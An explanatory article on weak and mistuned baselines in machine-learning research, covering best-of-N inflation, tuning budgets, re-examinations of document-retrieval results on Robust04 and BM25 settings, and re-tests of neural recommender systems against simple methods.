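# Weak and mistuned baselines in machine learning comparisons

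## What a baseline is for and how it comes to be weak

In machine learning, a baseline is the method, model or score that researchers compare a new method with. A score means little by itself. An accuracy of 84% may be good on one dataset, but on another where 90% of the examples have the same label, always guessing that label would score higher. Papers that propose a method therefore usually report how an older or simpler method scores on the same task, and readers treat the difference as the measure of progress. In several fields, including document retrieval and language model training, other researchers later reran the older methods more carefully, and much of the difference disappeared.

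The gap between the new method's score and the baseline's is supposed to show that the new idea caused the gain. But more training data, a bigger model, longer training, and three weeks of tuning instead of an afternoon also raise scores, and most of these would have raised the older method's score too. A comparison isolates the effect of the idea only to the extent that both methods get the same data, computing power and tuning effort. A comparison condition is any arm of an experiment other than the proposed method, together with its data, settings and tuning effort.

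*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a well-known example from language modelling, the task of predicting the next word of a text. Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements that had been credited to complex new network designs and found that the gains came from better-chosen settings. When they tuned every design equally, the plain LSTM, a network for sequences that had hardly changed since 1997, scored highest.

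### Settings, tuning and the held-out test

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the model's internal weights move at each training step. The researcher tunes hyperparameters by trying several settings and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, a set of examples reserved for such choices. The settings she may try make up the search space. The number of trials, or the computing or working time, that she spends on one method is its tuning budget. Finally, she scores the chosen model on a held-out test set, data that played no part in training or tuning.

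A baker with a new bread recipe does much the same. Oven temperature and baking time are her hyperparameters. She bakes loaves at different settings and keeps the setting her family likes best. This is tuning. Theting range she considers, 200 to 240 degrees and 30 to 50 minutes, is the search space, and her flour for twenty loaves is the tuning budget. Her family's choice may partly reflect their own peculiar tastes, so she serves the final loaf to strangers who have tasted none of the others. These strangers are the held-out test set. Suppose she wants to show that the new recipe beats the old one, but she bakes the old one only once, at the temperature that suited the new one. The strangers will prefer the new loaf because it is better, but this is little evidence that the new recipe is better, since she never tuned the old one.

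Cho's *Reality Checks* describes the ideal order of work. A research community first agrees on a few benchmark tasks. A researcher then forms a hypothesis about how to improve an algorithm, tunes the resulting method on a validation set, and only after that tests the tuned version on the agreed tasks. A baseline needs tuning as much as the new method does.

### How a baseline falls short

A baseline is weak if it scores below the best result that existing methods could give, whatever the reason. It helps to distinguish the reasons because they need different fixes.

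A baseline may be weak because the researcher chose the wrong method. On a standard task, the natural choice is the method with the best published result. But Reiter points out in *Use Proper Baselines!* that the ranking can change on a new dataset, so that method may not be the strongest baseline there. Ideally, he writes, a researcher would take several of the top methods and retune each for the new data.

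A baseline can also be weak because nobody tried the simple method. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of a reading-comprehension task, built from news passages, on which researchers had tested a series of complicated networks. A single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and simpler networks and linear classifiers outscored the complicated ones. Until someone ran these simpler methods, readers could not tell from the published scores that the added complexity was unnecessary.

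A mistuned baseline is an adequate method with poor settings. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* with a mock experiment in Lunar Lander, a small simulated landing task for programs that learn from reward. They ran a freely available implementation of DQN, a standard algorithm, with default settings suited to another task, and compared it with a supposedly new algorithm called DeepQ. DeepQ looked much better. Then they retuned DQN for Lunar Lander, and it improved so much that the comparison no longer favored DeepQ.

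A stale baseline is a score copied from an older paper although a better one for the same method is known. Copying can look scrupulous because the original researchers reported the score themselves. A copied score can also make the baseline too strong. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) notes that later researchers matched the published test scores of BERT, an influential language model, by reporting the best of twenty or a hundred random initializations. Comparing a single run of a new method with a copied best-of-a-hundred score puts the new method at a disadvantage.

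Finally, the baseline may have been run under a different protocol, with a different data split, different preprocessing, or a longer or shorter run. Patterson and colleagues report that shortening experiments on Atari video games, a common test for reinforcement learning, dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms. Scores from a long run and a short one then differ for reasons unrelated to either algorithm.

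A thorough ablation is not a substitute for a good baseline, though readers sometimes treat it as one. In an ablation, the researcher removes one component of the proposed method and measures how far the score falls. This shows which components contribute, whereas a baseline shows whether the whole method improves on what already existed. Each of a system's four components may add half a point while a well-tuned LSTM still outscores the full system. Lipton and Steinhardt want more ablations, because authors who propose many changes at once often hide the single change that improved the results, but they also call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method. Ablations can also be mistuned. If the researcher tuned the settings for the full system and then removes a component without retuning, some of the fall in the score may come from settings that no longer fit.

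### Unequal effort between equal methods

Suppose methods A and B are equally good. Each trial of either gives a score drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with mean 70 and standard deviation 2. The researcher who invented A runs 50 trials of it and reports the highest score, but runs only one trial of B.

The highest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.25, and the highest of 10 averages about 1.54. For normally distributed scores with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, the best score therefore averages 74.5 over 50 trials, 73.1 over 10, and 70 for a single trial. If A gets 50 trials and B gets one, A appears to lead by an average of 4.5 points. The average lead drops to 1.4 points if B gets 10 trials and to zero if B gets 50.

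All 51 trials come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score highest. Because 50 of them belong to A, A wins 98% of such experiments. Even if B gets ten trials, A wins 50 times out of 60, or 83%.

The source of the 4.5 points depends on why the trials differ. If they differ only by chance, the winning trial had a lucky random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, or validation examples that happened to suit the model. A fresh run of the winning setting, scored on fresh data, would then average 70 again, and the 4.5 points would be entirely best-of-N inflation, the upward bias in a score picked as the highest of N noisy trials. If the trials differ only because some settings are better, the winning setting will score 74.5 again, but B has equally good settings that nobody looked for. Real experiments mix the two. If chance accounts for half of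 the variance, a fresh run of A's winner averages about 72.2.

The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A held-out test set removes the luck of the validation examples, and retraining with new seeds removes the luck of the seed, but B would still be missing 49 trials.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage procedure as a reasonable start. The first stage searches over the settings, and the second reruns the best one with new seeds, usually many more of them. Only the scores from the second stage are reported. They concede that the first stage may pick a setting that isn't the best, so the final score tends to understate what the method can do and to seem more certain than it is. They also insist that the seed is not a hyperparameter, because trying a hundred seeds and keeping the best raises the score without improving the method.

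The same bias also arises when a language model's weights stay fixed. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers automatic searches over prompts and programs. If a search reuses the benchmark's questions, the winner's score may not accurately estimate how well the tuned system would do on new ones.

### Plotting the best score against the budget

If the best score depends on the number of trials, it is better to report it as a function of that number. Dodge and colleagues call this expected validation performance, which is the best validation score a researcher would get, on average, from n trials.

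The derivation is short. Let V be the score of one trial with randomly drawn settings. The best of n trials is at most v exactly when all n of them are at most v, and because the trials are independent the probability of that is P(V ≤ v) multiplied by itself n times. Subtracting the probability that all n fall strictly below v leaves the probability that the best equals v. Weighting each possible score by that probability and adding up gives

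E[best of n] = Σ v · ( P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ), where the sum is over all possible scores v.

The true probabilities are unknown, so Dodge and colleagues estimate P(V ≤ v) as the share of the researcher's own trials that scored v or less. This requires no further training runs, since tuning has already produced the scores. The formula does require random search, because the trials are not independent draws if a person or an adaptive program chose each setting based on the last result.

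Their first example compares logistic regression, a simple linear method, with a convolutional neural network at sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The accuracies that the paper prints for illustration include 31.1, 32.0, 38.8, 39.5 and 39.8 for logistic regression and 26.1, 26.4, 36.1, 38.9 and 40.5 for the network. Applying the formula to just these five scores per method gives the following.

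| Trials (n) | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.2 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 36.9 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| 5 | 39.6 | 39.7 |

The network has the higher best score but also more bad settings, so a researcher who can run only a few trials will probably do better with logistic regression. The two curves cross between four and five trials. They cross this early partly because these five scores include each method's best; with all 50 trials per method, Dodge and colleagues find the crossing at about ten. A paper that reported only the two maxima, 40.5 and 39.8, would make the network look like the better method without showing that this is true only with enough trials.

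The ranking also changed with the budget on a simpler version of the sentiment task, where they compared three ways of turning words into numbers: GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector; ELMo, which adjusts the vector to the surrounding sentence; and ELMo with further training on the task itself. GloVe was preferable for budgets under two hours, plain ELMo between roughly six hours and a day, and ELMo with further training for larger budgets such as ten days. An earlier paper had found plain ELMo better than the further-trained version, which is correct for the middle range of budgets.

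The curve can also be used to estimate how much tuning a published score took. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected best score reached the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on a graphics processor. The original BiDAF paper had not reported how the model was tuned. On SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a simple word-overlap baseline needed 2 trials to match its published score, while the paper's proposed model needed 20. With a larger budget, every method scored well above its published figure.

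*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the formula's estimates are too low on average whenever n exceeds one and the scores vary. This happens because the formula in effect draws n scores from the researcher's list with replacement, so it sometimes draws the same mediocre trial twice. Averaging over all sets of n different trials removes the bias. On the ten scores above, the correction puts the network ahead from the fourth trial, at 40.2 against 39.7. In the paper's simulations of document classification with 25 observed trials, the uncorrected curves put the wrong model ahead for budgets of 20 to 25. Plotting score against budget is still sound, but the exact point where two curves cross is unreliable.

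### What counts as an equal budget

Equal numbers of trials are easy to arrange but may take unequal amounts of computing time. In the sentiment example, one training run of the network took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while one run of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten trials of the network therefore take as long as 250 trials of logistic regression. The choice of unit can also change which method comes out ahead in recent work. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a test of a recent algorithm for training neural networks, finds that Muon does better for a given amount of data in all four tested workloads, but that the ranking at equal running time depends on factors such as model size and implementation.

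Search spaces are harder to make fair. Patterson and colleagues ask, as a minimum, that each method get the same number of settings. If one method has a single hyperparameter with six values to try, a method with two hyperparameters should get three values of one and two of the other. This rule doesn't determine where the values lie, and experiments with training algorithms show that this choice can by itself decide which method wins. Researchers may also know from years of use where the good settings of a popular method are, and a count of trials doesn't include that experience. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and instead ask researchers to report what they did.

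When two methods have unequal tuning budgets and the one with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because more tuning would only have helped the winner. If the one with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Readers need to know the budgets to apply this rule. In a random sample of fifty experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the bounds of the search.

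### Why good faith is not enough

In most papers, the same people build the new method and run the baseline. They have spent months with their own algorithm and know which settings suit it, but they have neither that time nor that knowledge for anyone else's. Patterson and colleagues call the result the designer's curse. It also takes more work to show that the old method cannot solve a problem than to show that the new one can, because one good setting is enough to show that a method works, while showing that it cannot work means trying a great many settings without success.

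Publication incentives also contribute to weak baselines. Lipton and Steinhardt observe that reviewers prize technical novelty, and a finding that the old method needed a different learning rate is not novel. *Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 position paper by Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko, is the usual reference for this complaint. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) cites it when suggesting that fierce competition over standard datasets may lead researchers to publish only their best results. Sculley and his co-authors recommend, among other things, that researchers keep a time-stamped record of experimental results throughout a project, which would at least show how many trials they ran to get the winning result.

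A researcher can end up with a weak baseline without ever deciding to do anything wrong. Reiter describes a new PhD student whose algorithm slightly beat the baseline in his first experiment and hugely beat it in all the others. The first baseline was a published result. The student had implemented the others himself, and he had carefully tuned his own algorithm but none of these baselines. Some of them scored barely above always choosing the most common answer. He showed all this openly to a senior colleague, and the problem came out only because the colleague asked about tuning. A researcher looks for a bug when her own method scores badly, but when the baseline scores badly, she accepts it because it is the result she hoped for.

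Some journals and conferences now use checklists. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that rely on machine learning, asks authors to give details of their tuning and justify their baselines as appropriate. Patterson and colleagues recommend that researchers put extra effort into the baseline, even at the risk of giving it a small advantage, and test it on tasks where its inventors have already worked hard to make it succeed. Reiter suggests having someone else implement, tune and evaluate the baselines, which takes the work away from a researcher who hopes they will do poorly.

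## Document retrieval: improvements that did not add up

Researchers in document retrieval have shared test data since the 1990s, so anyone can compare scores from different years to see whether they rise. The task is ad hoc retrieval, in which a system ranks a fixed collection of documents by how likely each is to be relevant to a new query. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation organized by the US standards institute NIST, supplies test collections of documents, queries (which TREC calls topics) and assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant. Research groups submit rankings, known as runs, and TREC publishes the scores. Robust04, the most important collection here, dates from 2004 and consists largely of news articles. *BERT-QE* (2020) gives its size as 528,155 documents and 249 queries.

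The usual score is average precision (AP). Each relevant document in the ranking gets a value, which is the share of documents down to and including it that are relevant. AP is the average of these values over all the relevant documents in the collection, counting zero for any that the system missed. If a topic has three relevant documents and the system puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the AP is 0.72. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean over all topics, though many papers call this AP too.

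Two simple methods recur in the dispute. BM25, from the mid-1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains. In the form that *Latent Terms* (2026) gives, the score is

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) / ( f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / avgdl) ), where the sum is over the query words t.

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, |D| is the document's length, avgdl is the average length in the collection, and IDF(t) is larger for rarer words. The researcher sets k₁, which controls how much repetition counts, and b, which controls the correction for length. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word add 1.7 times as much to the score as one occurrence if k₁ is 0.9, but 7.4 times as much if k₁ is 25. Length makes no difference if b is 0, but if b is 1, a document twice as long needs twice as many occurrences for the same score.

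RM3 is a form of query expansion. It runs the query once, treats the top few documents as relevant, adds their most characteristic words to the query and searches again. Its three settings are how many documents to use, how many words to add, and how much weight to give the original query.

### Ten years of results beside the original runs

In *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) gathered a decade of published scores on TREC collections. The same group's workshop paper, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, counts 108 papers, with 87 from the field's main conference, SIGIR (1998–2008), and 21 from another conference, CIKM (2004–2008). The group recorded each paper's baseline score and improved score, then plotted each pair by year next to the best and the median of the runs originally submitted to TREC.

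Almost every paper showed a gain, but over the years neither the baselines nor the improved scores rose. Baselines often scored below the median run by the original participants. Only three papers reported a score above the best original automatic run on their collection, even though the later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored 0.248 on the TREC 7 collection with BM25 and query expansion, which beat all but four of the results published on that collection since its release.

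The best of many submitted runs is a demanding standard, since the top score in a large pool is partly luck, as Armstrong and colleagues concede. But the lack of an upward trend doesn't depend on that standard. The same kind of plot did show progress on another task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so the method could detect improvement where it existed.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016), in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, found a more serious problem. TREC topics come with a short title and longer descriptions. The best TREC runs had often used the full text, while many of the later papers used only titles, which give a system less information. When Kharazmi and colleagues redrew the survey's main figure using only title-based results, later papers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection shown, and on two collections most published results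 beat it. The claim that retrieval had not improved for a decade was therefore too strong, but the correction did not overturn the finding that many papers used weak baselines.

### Neural rankers and a tuned baseline

In the 2010s, researchers began to rank documents with neural networks. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (December 2018), Lin tuned two older methods, BM25 and RM3, and ran them on the same splits of Robust04 as two recent neural papers, which he did not name. He searched grids of 760 settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. He tuned RM3 twice, once with the BM25 settings fixed and once with both sets of settings tuned together.

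| AP on Robust04 | Paper 1 | Paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's strongest non-neural baseline | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
| The paper's best neural model | 0.2971 | 0.272 |
| Lin's BM25 | 0.2526 | 0.2528 |
| Lin's BM25 with RM3, tuned separately | 0.2954 | 0.2991 |
| Lin's BM25 with RM3, tuned together | 0.2973 | 0.2956 |

The baselines had different faults. The first paper's team had tuned their basic word-matching method as well as Lin did (0.2499 against his 0.2496), but they built RM3 on top of it, and RM3 worked slightly better on top of BM25. Switching to BM25 removed nearly all of the reported gain in AP, although the neural model kept a small lead in the share of relevant documents among the top 20. The second paper's BM25 scored only 0.238, and the paper did not include RM3, though, as Lin says, its main experiments were on a different collection.

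Lin gives two reasons why the same method scores differently when different researchers run it. First, implementations called BM25 differ in dozens of small choices, such as how they split text into words. Second, researchers put different amounts of effort into tuning, which he thinks matters more. He attributes the neglect of baselines to confirmation bias rather than misconduct. He also stresses that two papers prove only that such cases exist.

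In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019), Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues searched eleven conferences and journals from 2005 to 2018 for results on Robust04. They examined 130 papers, of which 109 gave usable AP scores, and 18 of those proposed neural methods. They compared the scores with the median TREC run (0.258), the best TREC run (0.333), and RM3 with default settings.

| | All 109 papers | The 18 neural papers |
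|---|---|---|
| Baseline below the TREC median | 36 (33%) | 8 (44%) |
| Best result below the TREC median | 25 (23%) | 4 (22%) |
| Best result below untuned RM3 | 65 (60%) | 12 (67%) |

Again there was no upward trend. Only six papers beat the best run of 2004, and the highest score, 0.3686, dated from 2009. Some of the 109 papers were about speed or other matters rather than achieving a high score, so the shares overstate the problem somewhat. The neural papers look much like the rest, though there are only 18 of them. This suggests that weak baselines were a habit of the whole field and that neural researchers inherited it.

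### Does a gain survive on a stronger system?

A weak baseline would matter less if gains were additive, meaning that a technique that improves a weak system also improves a strong one. Researchers could then test an idea on any convenient system and add it to the best one later. But two techniques may fix the same fault. Suppose a search for "car" misses documents that only use "automobile". A thesaurus would find them, but RM3 may already have added "automobile" to the query after finding it in the top documents. The thesaurus would then improve plain BM25 a good deal and add almost nothing to BM25 with RM3.

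Armstrong and colleagues tested whether gains add up by switching standard techniques on and off in one search engine. Kharazmi and colleagues report that the gains were additive on average but not in every case. They then tried newer techniques on a wider range of systems, applying six methods of diversification, which reorders results so that the top of the list covers several meanings of a query, to 71 runs from TREC's web track. A significant gain over a weak run was a poor predictor of a gain over a strong one, and some strong runs got worse. Testing on several weak baselines helped little, at best making serious harm to a strong system less likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a later study did find additivity in diversification after better tuning, so the question was still open when they ran their own test.

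They used each of five neural ranking models from MatchZoo, a public toolkit, to rerank the output of tuned BM25 with RM3. Each document's final score was a weighted average of its neural and RM3 scores, with the weight chosen on validation data. The baseline alone scored 0.3033, higher than 86 of the 109 papers.

| Five-fold test on Robust04 | AP | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with RM3 | 0.3033 | |
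| with DSSM | 0.3026 | −0.0007 |
| with CDSSM | 0.2995 | −0.0038 |
| with KNRM | 0.3036 | +0.0003 |
| with DUET | 0.3051 | +0.0018 |
| with DRMM | 0.3152 | +0.0119 |

Only DRMM's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0032), and it remained so after a correction for testing several models. A second test with a different split gave the same result, with only one significant gain among the five models. DRMM's gain was half that reported in the original DRMM paper, where it scored 0.279 against 0.255 for the paper's own BM25 baseline.

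The other four models may still be useful. The experiment used MatchZoo's implementations, which may be worse than the originals, and trained them only on the judgments for Robust04's 249 topics. DRMM mainly matches words, while three of the others try to match meanings, and Yang and colleagues suggest that such models may need more training data than this. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), a survey that Lin co-wrote, reports that Yates and colleagues later repeated the finding with more models and different code, so faulty implementations are a less likely explanation.

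A gain over a strong system doesn't guarantee an equal or larger gain over a weaker one either, though reviewers who ask for a strong baseline often assume it does. Two systems can have the same score and fail on different queries, so a technique that fixes the main fault of one may do little for the other. A technique may also need the rest of the system to be strong. A reranker, for example, can only reorder the documents that the first search found, so even an excellent one helps little if that search missed most of the relevant documents.

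The retrieval experiments concern whether a gain over a weak baseline carries over to a strong one, and this argument concerns the reverse, so the two are compatible. A gain over a strong baseline is good evidence that a technique adds something to the best existing methods, but the size of the gain is specific to the two systems compared. A gain over a weak baseline may not be evidence that the technique adds anything to the best methods.

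### The recantation

Lin doubted that neural rankers were better, but only when researchers lacked the huge logs of users' searches and clicks that search companies alone have. BERT, which Google released in October 2018, removed the need for such logs because it had learned a great deal about language from ordinary text before being trained to rank.

*Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) applied BERT to MS MARCO, a collection of real web queries with passages that answer them. Systems are scored by the reciprocal of the first relevant passage's rank, averaged over queries, with zero for a query if no relevant passage is in the top ten. On the test set, Microsoft's BM25 baseline scored 0.165, the best earlier system 0.281, and BERT 0.359. BERT's gain over the earlier system is more informative than its larger gain over BM25, because other researchers had every reason to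 make the earlier system as good as they could.

In March 2019, Lin and two colleagues put his argument to a harder test in *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval*, which compared BERT with his own tuned baseline on Robust04, BM25 with RM3. They scored individual sentences with BERT and combined the best sentence scores with the original document score. The gain over the baseline was highly statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁷), though they acknowledged that some older non-neural systems still scored higher on Robust04.

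By December 2019 Lin had changed his mind. He set out to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs" in *The neural hype, justified!*, published in *SIGIR Forum*, the newsletter that had carried his complaint. According to *Neural Networks in the Information Retrieval Community* (Keyaki, 2022), a Japanese commentary on the piece, Lin accepted that the gains from BERT and related models were large and real.

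The recantation was about whether neural ranking worked, and it did not make the earlier comparisons valid. BERT's success did not change the 2019 finding that four models failed to improve on tuned RM3. If anything, the strong baseline helped BERT's case, because BERT passed a test that most earlier neural models had failed. The field had announced significant gains for two decades without getting much better, and it needed a way to recognize a real gain.

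### Tuned BM25 against the retrievers of 2026

BM25 is still competitive, and researchers still run it with poor settings. The main alternative is now dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns the query and each document into vectors and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Much of the recent evidence comes from deep-research agents, which are language models that search repeatedly before answering a question.

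One such benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 hard questions and about 100,000 documents that average more than 5,000 words. BM25 looked poor on it at first, which *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) traces to the default settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4. Settings meant for long documents raised an agent's recall by 76.8% and its accuracy by 71.0%.

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) held the agent fixed and changed only BM25's k₁ and b. Accuracy on 100 questions rose from 64% to 82%. The best values they found were near k₁ = 16 and b = 1. Lin's 2018 grid had stopped at k₁ = 4, which was ample for news articles, but a researcher who reused it here would have missed the best settings even after searching the whole grid.

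Their comparison with dense retrieval is less well controlled. With the language model gpt-5, the benchmark's released agents had scored 58.3% using BM25 and 73.0% using a dense retriever, while the new agent scored 74.6% using tuned BM25. But the new agent could look through up to 1,000 results per search instead of five, and had separate tools for browsing and reading. Hsu and colleagues did not give the dense retriever the same depth and tools, so it may now be the one at a disadvantage. They attribute the earlier BM25 scores mainly to poor settings and shallow searches, and their experiments support this. It is unknown whether BM25 would still match a dense retriever under equal conditions.

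Other results of 2026 also favor BM25, though several of the test sets suit it:

- *SAGE* (2026) finds that BM25 beats retrievers based on language models by roughly 30% on short-answer questions put to a research agent. Agents tend to write strings of keywords, whereas these retrievers learned from natural questions. On open-ended questions one of them was slightly ahead.
- In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a study of questions about company documents, BM25 led dense retrieval by 83.0 to 70.0 and by 81.9 to 66.5 when both returned ten documents. It kept a lead of 10 to 12 points when the questions were paraphrases. The questions contain exact terms, and the wrong documents resemble the right ones in meaning, which helps a method that matches words.
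- *FormBench* (2026), on patents for chemical formulations, reports 0.375 for BM25 and 0.232 for the best embedding model without training on the task. Its queries come from the passages themselves and so share their words. Four commercial models scored below 0.01, which is so low that a fault in the set-up seems worth ruling out.

The question of additivity has also returned. Language models can now rewrite or expand a query before the search, a modern relative of RM3, and researchers often demonstrate the benefit on BM25. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) finds that methods which consistently help BM25 do not reliably help dense retrievers. BM25 with a good expansion often matches or nearly matches a dense retriever given the original query. This makes it an alternative that requires no retriever training or vector index, but the comparison is uneven because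 only BM25 gets the language model's help.

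## Recommender systems: old methods retuned

A recommender system predicts what a person will choose, such as the next film she will watch, from records of her past choices and those of other people. The records form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and the system estimates what belongs in them.

Researchers study two versions of the task. In rating prediction, the cells hold ratings, such as one to five stars. The usual score is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings, so lower is better. In top-n recommendation, the cells record only that a user chose an item, and the system gives each user a short ranked list. Researchers hide some choices and check whether they appear in the list. With one hidden item per user, the hit rate at 10 is the share of users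 whose hidden item appears in their top ten. Another measure, NDCG, also depends on the item's position, with a score of 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0 below the cutoff.

Nearest-neighbour methods date from the 1990s. The item-based version recommends items whose columns resemble those of items the user has already chosen. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, whose re-test comes below, measure the similarity of items i and j as

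s(i, j) = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / ( ‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h ).

If the cells contain only ones and zeros, rᵢ · rⱼ is the number of users who chose both items, and ‖rᵢ‖ is the square root of the number who chose item i. The shrink term h is a hyperparameter that mainly lowers the similarity of rarely chosen items. Suppose two people chose the same two films and nobody else chose either. If h is 0, the films have a similarity of 1, the highest possible, based on only two people. If h is 10, the similarity falls to 0.17. For two films chosen by 1,000 people each, 800 of whom chose both, the same change lowers the similarity only from 0.80 to 0.79.

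Matrix factorization gives each user a vector p and each item a vector q, both with d numbers, and predicts the cell from their dot product:

score = b + b_user + b_item + Σ p_f · q_f, where the sum runs over the d positions.

The b terms account for generous users and popular items. A user with the vector (0.9, −0.4) and a film with the vector (0.8, 0.5) have a dot product of 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. Training finds the vectors that best reproduce the known cells. The researcher sets d, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and the strength of regularization, a penalty on large vectors that reduces fitting to noise in the data.

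### Seven neural recommenders against simple methods

By the late 2010s, most new recommenders used neural networks. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested whether these recommenders beat older methods. To avoid selecting only weak papers, they searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 for every long paper that proposed a deep-learning method for top-n recommendation, and found 18. They required working code and at least one dataset whose training-test split they could obtain or reconstruct. Only seven papers met both requirements, even after the researchers wrote to authors for missing material and waited 30 days.

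They ran each neural method on its original data with the best settings its inventors had reported. They compared it with user-based and item-based nearest neighbours, nearest-neighbour variants that also use item descriptions, two methods based on short random walks between users and items (P³α and RP³β), and the same list of most popular items for everyone. They used an automatic search to try 35 settings of each tunable baseline on each dataset. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to these baselines.

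| Neural method | Dataset and measure | Neural score | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a, hit rate at 5 | 0.807 | 0.823 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision at 10 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.077 | 0.184 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall at 50 | 0.054 | 0.214 |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, NDCG at 10 | 0.554 | 0.565 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall at 20 | 0.184 | 0.291 |
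| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall at 20 | 0.263 | 0.220 |

The table gives examples, and some of the six methods did better elsewhere. NeuMF clearly beat all the simple methods on MovieLens 1M, though it lost to SLIM, a linear model from 2011. The table also slightly favors the baselines, because it compares each neural method with the best of several simple ones. This matters little for CDL, which scored a quarter as high as the best baseline. On Pinterest the margin is small, but two baselines beat NeuMF on every measure, so the result can't be explained by a single baseline scoring well by chance.

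Some of the original baselines were mistuned. The CMN paper's item-based nearest-neighbour baseline left out the shrink term, and the NeuMF paper tuned only the number of neighbours. On a third dataset, Epinions, CMN beat every personalized baseline with a hit rate at 5 of 0.420, but recommending the most popular items, which the CMN paper had not tried, scored 0.543.

SpectralCF's advantage depended on an unusual data split. On the MovieLens split that its inventors had shared, its recall at 20 was 50% higher than the best baseline's. Popular items were far more common in that test set than they would be in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new random splits as the paper described, SpectralCF did slightly worse than simply recommending the most popular items.

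Mult-VAE was the exception, beating the best simple baseline by 10% to 20%. Its lead over a tuned SLIM on the Netflix data was much smaller in recall at 20 (0.263 to 0.255), and the two were about equal on NDCG.

### What the longer follow-up added

The follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), added two more conference series, bringing the sample to 26 papers, 12 of them reproducible. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours outperformed eight of the 12. The team also tuned stronger non-neural methods, including matrix factorization and linear models. With these included, only Mult-VAE was clearly better than the baselines, and only on one dataset. One of the added linear models, EASE, dates from 2019, so the original researchers could not have used it, but most of the others were available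 to them.

The follow-up also describes how a weak baseline spreads. CVAE consistently beat CDL, but CDL was weaker than simple methods in most settings. Later researchers compared their networks with earlier ones and claimed progress. NeuMF became one of the most common baselines of this kind.

Long training times make the problem worse. On MovieLens 1M, NeuMF took four hours to train. The linear models SLIM and EASE took four minutes and about 12 seconds, respectively, and both were more accurate. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues suggest that long training times lead researchers to copy settings from earlier papers, even if those settings were found on other data. Some researchers also gave every baseline the same vector length, usually 64, which can handicap a method that needs a different length.

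Researchers can also make a new method look better through their choice of datasets and measures. The 12 reproducible papers used 18 different datasets. A researcher who tests ten independent measures at the 5% significance level and reports only the successes has a 40% chance of finding at least one gain where none exists. Several teams also chose the number of training passes by looking at test scores, which let the new method keep its best score from several tries on data meant to prevent such selection.

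### MovieLens 10M: five years of gains over a mistuned baseline

Published scores in rating prediction seemed to improve steadily, whereas those in document retrieval had shown no upward trend. On MovieLens 10M, a public set of film ratings that researchers split at random into 90% training and 10% test data, the best published RMSE fell from 0.7815 in 2013 to 0.7634 in 2017. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, reran the older methods and found that these gains depended on poor baseline scores.

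The published scores already gave reason to suspect that the baselines were mistuned. Two essentially identical versions of matrix factorization scored 0.8256 and 0.803. Bayesian matrix factorization, which averages predictions over many plausible sets of vectors, had one of the worst scores on MovieLens 10M, although it had done better than other ways of training the same model in the earlier Netflix Prize competition.

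| Method on MovieLens 10M | Published RMSE | RMSE when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, gradient descent | 0.8256 and 0.803 | 0.7720 |
| Bayesian matrix factorization | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
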